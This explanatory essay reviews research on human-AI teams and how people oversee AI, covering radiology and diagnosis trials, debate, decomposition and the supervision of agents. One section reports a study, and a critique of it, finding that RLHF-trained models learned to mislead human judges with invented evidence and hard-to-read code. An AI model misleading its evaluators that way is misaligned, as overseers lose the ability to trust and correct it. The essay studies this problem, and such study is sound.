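Vaccaro and colleagues used language models to compile the update, which introduces another risk. OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records, kept 2,403, read those papers and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. The researchers and a model from Anthropic each checked 30 papers at each stage. The Anthropic model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from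 different companies may make the same mistakes, and call for larger independent checks.

The update still reproduces the pattern that the same researchers found in older studies without using this pipeline. The software's errors are therefore unlikely to have created the pattern, although they could have changed its size.

### Radiologists who gave a good model too little weight

An experiment with chest X-rays offers an explanation for why teams fall short, which the averages can't provide. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read films from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the film alone, with an AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable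 Minds* (2026) describes one version of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 films, 15 per condition.

Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. Yet its predictions did not improve the participants' average performance, whereas the clinical history did.

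The radiologists' stated probabilities moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. They did better with its help when it was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. Its help was also useful when they were unsure of their own reading and harmful when they were confident in it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The first is *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. The second is a form of correlation neglect, because the AI's evidence and their own came from the same film. A simplified version of their account is

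$$\text{odds after advice} = \text{own odds} \times (\text{AI's evidence})^{w}$$

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its output changes the odds of disease. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, the right value of *w* is 1, and automation neglect means a lower value.

Suppose 10 per cent of films show a disease, and a radiologist with *w* = ½ puts the chance of it in one film at 20 per cent. The AI's estimate is 50 per cent, which is 9 times the initial odds. She multiplies her own odds by 3, the square root of 9, which gives 43 per cent. If the AI has detected nothing she hadn't already seen, the right answer is still 20 per cent, so the advice has made her estimate worse.

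Now suppose the AI gives 95 per cent because of a faint sign that she overlooked. The same rule moves her estimate to 77 per cent, which is too low but much better than 20. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting the AI were the only error, it would just waste some of the benefit. Ignoring the overlap, however, can make advice harmful.

They then calculated who should read each film, taking account of the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom the radiologist with the AI's help. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the two together would have been the best choice for many more patients. The right division of work therefore depends on radiologists' training as well as on the model. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which people also gave too little weight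 to AI advice, which came as a recommendation without a probability. This suggests that the first error isn't peculiar to radiologists or to numerical predictions.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found a related pattern in records of everyday work at a large hospital system, where 389 radiologists read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with 97 per cent of the AI's negative results but only 84 per cent of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported, and the share later fell. The radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or become too ready to follow it, but these figures don't show which, or how many of the rejections were mistakes.

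### Doctors diagnosing with a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether doctors reason better when they can consult OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In late 2023, they randomly assigned physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work with or without it. Medical Economics' *Can artificial intelligence contribute to improved clinical reasoning* reports that 50 physicians took part and that those without GPT-4 could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service.

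In their review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of 50 physicians. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians who could consult it missed most of its potential benefit. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from access to GPT-4.

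The scores also don't show what went wrong. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, as the radiologists partly did, or asked questions that never produced them. Physicians who reject correct suggestions need help weighing advice, while those who never receive them need training in how to consult the model. Goh and colleagues concluded that both the technology and the workforce need development.

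Other experiments that Margondai and colleagues review show how much the task matters. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. In another trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A hospital therefore can't rely on its radiologists' impressions to tell whether a model helps them.

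Many of these results concern models that developers have since replaced. A later trial of treatment decisions by 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, also used GPT-4 and ended in April 2024. The 2026 update adds to the delay by excluding work that hasn't passed peer review. Newer models may give better advice but may also leave people fewer errors to correct, so the complementarity figure could rise or fall.

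### Confidence that tracks errors

A person could use even a mediocre model well if its confidence showed which answers were wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

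Sensitivity differs from calibration. A model that is right 66 per cent of the time and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but people cannot use its confidence to decide which answers to reject.

Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and judge which of four colours was most common. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five assistants:

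| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The assistants in the first four rows were equally accurate, but people did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. The least accurate assistant, in the last row, led to better final decisions than any of the first three. Its users scored 78 per cent with its help, compared with 57 per cent for users alone and 55 per cent for the assistant alone.

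A simple calculation shows how this is possible. If people could identify every wrong answer from the last assistant, they would accept its right answers (55 per cent of the total) and use their own judgement on the other 45 per cent. If they were right on 57 per cent of those, the total would be

$$0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.57 = 0.81$$

They came close to this. The same calculation gives 84 per cent for the more accurate assistant in the fourth row, so its users left more of the available benefit unused.

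This experiment may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference. They compared studies that displayed confidence with studies that didn't, regardless of the quality of the confidence scores. If many scores were uninformative, the comparison could have hidden the benefit of good ones.

A hospital shouldn't expect gains as large as these. The researchers set the assistants' sensitivity artificially, and 0.99 is almost perfect. Each assistant had only 21 to 23 users, and the immediate feedback gave them an unusually good chance to learn what the assistant's confidence meant. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities too, but combined them badly with their own evidence.

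### Does a negative average mean removing the person?

The −0.23 average compares each team with whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the AI. In about a third of the comparisons that was the person, so the figure doesn't show that the AI would have done better without people. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared teams with the AI alone across all the studies in their 2024 meta-analysis, the average was 0.30 in the teams' favour, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Replacing every team with its AI would therefore probably not have improved the average result. But where the AI was clearly stronger than the person, teams were less accurate than the AI alone.

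Even when a team makes more errors than the model alone, a hospital may have good reason to keep a person, because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a model alone makes 80 errors in 1,000 films, four of which are missed tumours. With a radiologist, there are 90 errors, but only one is a missed tumour. If the hospital counts a missed tumour as 50 ordinary errors, the model alone does as much harm as 276 ordinary errors, and the team does about half as much, equal to 139.

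Vaccaro and colleagues accept this argument for radiology and bail decisions, provided that people do reduce the number of rare, serious errors. Most experiments can't show whether they do. In the version of the X-ray experiment described above, each radiologist read 60 films. A fault that affects one film in 1,000 has a 94 per cent chance of being absent from a set that size. The hospital would have to test for such faults deliberately, for instance with planted films.

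Test cases with known answers also leave out value judgements, such as how many false alarms a hospital should accept to find one more cancer. They don't measure whether a patient can get an explanation or hold someone responsible. These are reasons to give a person some role, but that person needn't approve every output. A radiologist could help set the threshold for false alarms, investigate unusual failures and hear patients' appeals, while the model alone reads the films on which her approval would make the reports less accurate.

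## What can people check when the model is better than they are?

A radiologist who leaves some films to a model still needs to know whether it reads them well. Checking this gets harder as the model improves, and the difficulty differs between the three roles.

A rater can reward only what looks right to her. If a chatbot's answer about a shadow on a lung contains a subtle mistake but sounds confident, she may prefer it to a correct answer that reads less well, and training will then make the chatbot give more answers like it.

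When the model is more accurate than the final decision-maker, her disagreement alone is a poor reason to override it. Suppose the model is right on 98 per cent of films and the radiologist on 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 11.6 per cent of films, and she is right on only about 16 per cent of those. People may also look less carefully when the model is good. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

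A collaborator contributes skills she learned by doing the work, and she may lose them if the model does most of that work.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it.

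After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their mistakes. For the stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For the programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

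Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they report that the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), when the average story had about 5,000, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the researchers repeated the training for one of the two reward models with the full stories, accuracy rose along with the reward.

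The critique has gaps too. It also switched to a different language model and had that model reason before answering. Cutting the text again in this new set-up lowered accuracy but didn't reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The critique didn't repeat the study with people or retrain the programming model.

In a reply published with the critique, the original team argues that real raters can't check long texts in limited time either. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the story from the reward model, but not for hiding most of it from the model that had to answer.

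The 2024 experiment is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept persuasive mistakes, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF adds to the problem. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Critiques and evidence

One remedy is to have a model help the person judging. In the simplest version, the model lists an answer's faults, and the person checks the list before rating the answer. The list can save her from searching a long answer unaided, but it also directs her attention to the faults on it.

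*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four readers towards one opinion, but a sample of one paper and four readers is too small to establish that.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues varied how much of an AI's work human judges could see. At Google DeepMind, they had people check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individuals working alone.

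The checker had low confidence on 280 of the sentences and was right on only 60.5 per cent of those. A majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3 per cent. The researchers therefore kept the checker's verdicts on the other sentences and gave these 280 to people, showing them different parts of the checker's work.

When people saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate where the checker was right and less accurate where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they could test the sentence against the quotations without being given a conclusion. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the checker was right and didn't fall where it was wrong.

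With majority votes from these evidence-assisted people on the 280 sentences, the combined system was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent with votes from unaided people. The assisted people removed more than a quarter of the AI's errors by judging about 15 per cent of the sentences.

Practice may account for part of that two-point difference, because many of the assisted raters had done the task before. In a later round, practised raters working without assistance brought the combined system to 90.3 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A hospital that introduced such an assistant would have to keep testing whether it still helped.

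### Two models argue and a person decides

*Debate* gives the judge an opponent for every argument. It usually works as follows:

1. Two copies of a model each receive one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds and respond to each other.
3. A judge who knows less about the subject decides which answer is correct.

Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is correct only half the time. This comparison favours debate, since a real adviser should be right more often.

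In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims before and after questioning either one AI adviser or two who debated each other. The advisers could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser. Participants with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of single-adviser sessions and 9 per cent of debate sessions.

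Depending on their instructions, model judges did about as well as people or better. After debates, a model averaged 69.8 per cent by default and 78.5 per cent when told to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer models and unfamiliar scientific developments, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Their experiments involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among those who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those with a single adviser.

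Debate probably helped less than the debate group's rise in score suggests. Guessing would score 50 per cent on these questions, so a group that started at 41 per cent might have improved without any help. Comparing the final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, is safer. Combined votes from several people, weighted by their confidence after the debate, scored 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve scores.

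Five commercial models scored between 85 and 93 per cent on the same kind of question before they read any debate. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which makes the gap between people and models look wider. But even after a debate, people scored far lower than the models. If the hospital only wanted correct answers to questions like these, it would do better to ask a model than to have a person judge two models' arguments.

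Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge can't look up. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which it raised weaker judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judges. The gains shrink or disappear when the judge can get the same information. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where people could search the web themselves, a one-round debate produced no improvement.

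### Checking one part at a time

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. *Decomposition* divides a large question into smaller ones, and the person answers or checks each one before the results are combined.

A court can issue a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit, but it still has to check that the claim meets legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes software that goes through a debt case one requirement at a time, such as the date of the last payment, and cites passages for the reviewer. Reviewers with the software were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it and took over 25 per cent less time. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt. These comparisons are with people working alone, so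 they show that the software helps reviewers, but not whether reviewers using the software do better than the software alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compares groups of three people with models on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception, bias and unsafe plans. One form of help listed up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. Another divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers that the model was confident about:

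| | Three candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions, alone → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong, alone → with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

People who checked the model's subtasks were only slightly more accurate overall than unaided people and the model alone, which scored about 63 per cent. But they caught far fewer of the model's mistakes than unaided people did, and catching those mistakes is why an overseer needs a second judge.

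The details suggest why. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. People shown candidate answers sometimes had the right one in front of them when the model's favourite was wrong. In those cases, people who picked from the list on two datasets chose the right answer only 11 and 16 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The researchers had hidden which answer the model favoured, so the wrong answers or the reasons given for them must have been convincing in themselves.

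These comparisons can't prove that citations made the difference, because they were observational and their questions differ from those in the court study. Still, Jain and colleagues' direct comparison also suggests that people gain more from material they can check than from being given a conclusion.

### Does the person still add anything?

On factual questions, people may help more by making different mistakes from the model than by knowing more. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two models from different companies and 0.41 for a model and a group of people. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either member of a pair had it, two models would get 75 per cent right, and a model paired with a group of people would get 78 to 79 per cent.

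Nobody has such a perfect way of picking. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two parties. The study included only tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent in screening, so it provides little evidence about tasks that models have nearly mastered.

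Jain and colleagues did find a usable rule, because their checker's confidence was a fairly good indicator of where the checker was weak. People's value as judges would therefore depend on whether the hospital could identify which films to send them.

### Supervising an agent that works for hours

In all these experiments, a person judges an answer or a plan. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and checking the results, to reach a goal. Margondai and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of task an AI can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024. According to one analysis, the length is about a quarter of that if the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

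Suppose the hospital asks an agent to find out why its X-ray model misses pneumonia on bedside films. Over six hours, the agent gathers films, corrects labels, retrains the model and writes a report. The radiologist responsible for it can supervise in four ways:

| Her part | What she can catch | What limits her |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | A harmful action before it happens | Approval becomes routine, and steps that look harmless singly may add up to a mistake |
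| Watch and interrupt | A run that is going wrong | Attention fades when failures are rare |
| Review the results | Faults in the finished work | The harm may already have happened, and the records are long |
| Set goals and limits | Whole classes of action, such as changing the test films | She can forbid only what she foresees |

Faas and colleagues, drawing on Baum and Laux, call the last three synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory oversight. They expect periodic review to become more common because it lets one person cover more work. But that person then reads a smaller share of the work. If the radiologist reads only the agent's own summary, she has no independent reason to doubt it. She could instead rerun the new model on films the agent never had access to.

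Step-by-step approval depends on people recognising dangerous plans. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, groups of three unaided people correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans for agents. Groups given candidate answers correctly judged 81.2 per cent, and groups given subtasks 84.9 per cent, though help made people more accurate about safe plans. Small differences add up over a long run. If an agent proposes four unsafe plans and the group's judgements are independent, the group catches all four about 65 per cent of the time unaided and 43 per cent of the time with candidate answers.

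Supervision also takes time, which estimates of AI's speed can leave out. Models are widely said to finish professional tasks about a hundred times faster than experts, but Margondai and colleagues point out that this figure includes only computing time, not the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into everything else. People can also misjudge the time themselves. The experienced programmers who were slower with AI tools, for example, believed they were faster.

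Interviews with software developers also suggest that automation can condense and intensify people's work instead of lightening it. Faas and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and others on developers who supervise coding agents among the studies that found this. Interviews can reveal such pressure, but they don't measure how often developers approve actions they should have stopped.

### Can people lose the skill to check?

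The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced routine AI assistance. When working without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, or precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it.

Margondai and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Only 19 endoscopists took part, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection.

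Older technologies have had mixed effects on their users' skills. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. An overseer needs similar abilities, so pilots are probably a better comparison than students. But pilots' work differs from radiologists', and no study with a strong design has yet shown that AI assistance causes doctors to lose skill.

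### Keep judging, or set the rules?

Jain and colleagues argue that assistance can keep human judgement useful even when models are more accurate overall. Models' abilities are uneven, so people may still do better on particular cases. People are also the authority on their own preferences, which change. And an organisation that doesn't fully trust a model has reason not to rely only on other models to evaluate it.

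Margondai and colleagues instead propose moving people away from routine review. People would specify the work, handle exceptions, evaluate results and take responsibility for them, and the organisation would openly automate the rest. They base this partly on experiments in which human review made a stronger model's decisions worse. They acknowledge that this shift in work barely appears in labour-market data so far. In Denmark, two years after AI chatbots arrived, records covering 25,000 workers showed no significant effect on hours or earnings.

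The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because audits also depend on human judgement. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between deciding what counts as success and verifying that the result achieves it. People can rely on a model without losing the first skill, but they probably need practice to keep the second. A hospital that took every radiologist off routine scan reading might have nobody able to audit the model ten years later.

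People can check some of a model's work even when the model is better than they are. A biopsy can show whether a shadow was cancer, and a test can show whether a program works. Other questions, such as how frank a chatbot should be with patients, call for people's views however capable the model is. Long technical work with no quick test, such as the agent's six-hour investigation, is harder to check. Assistance would help most there, but the experiments with human judges have mostly used short questions with known answers.

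Where audits do depend on expertise, people need practice to maintain it. Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled work without AI, like pilots' recurrent training in manual flying. If the radiologist practised on live cases at the error rates above, she would make about 80 more mistakes per 1,000 films than the model. She could instead practise on old films with known outcomes, where her mistakes would harm nobody.
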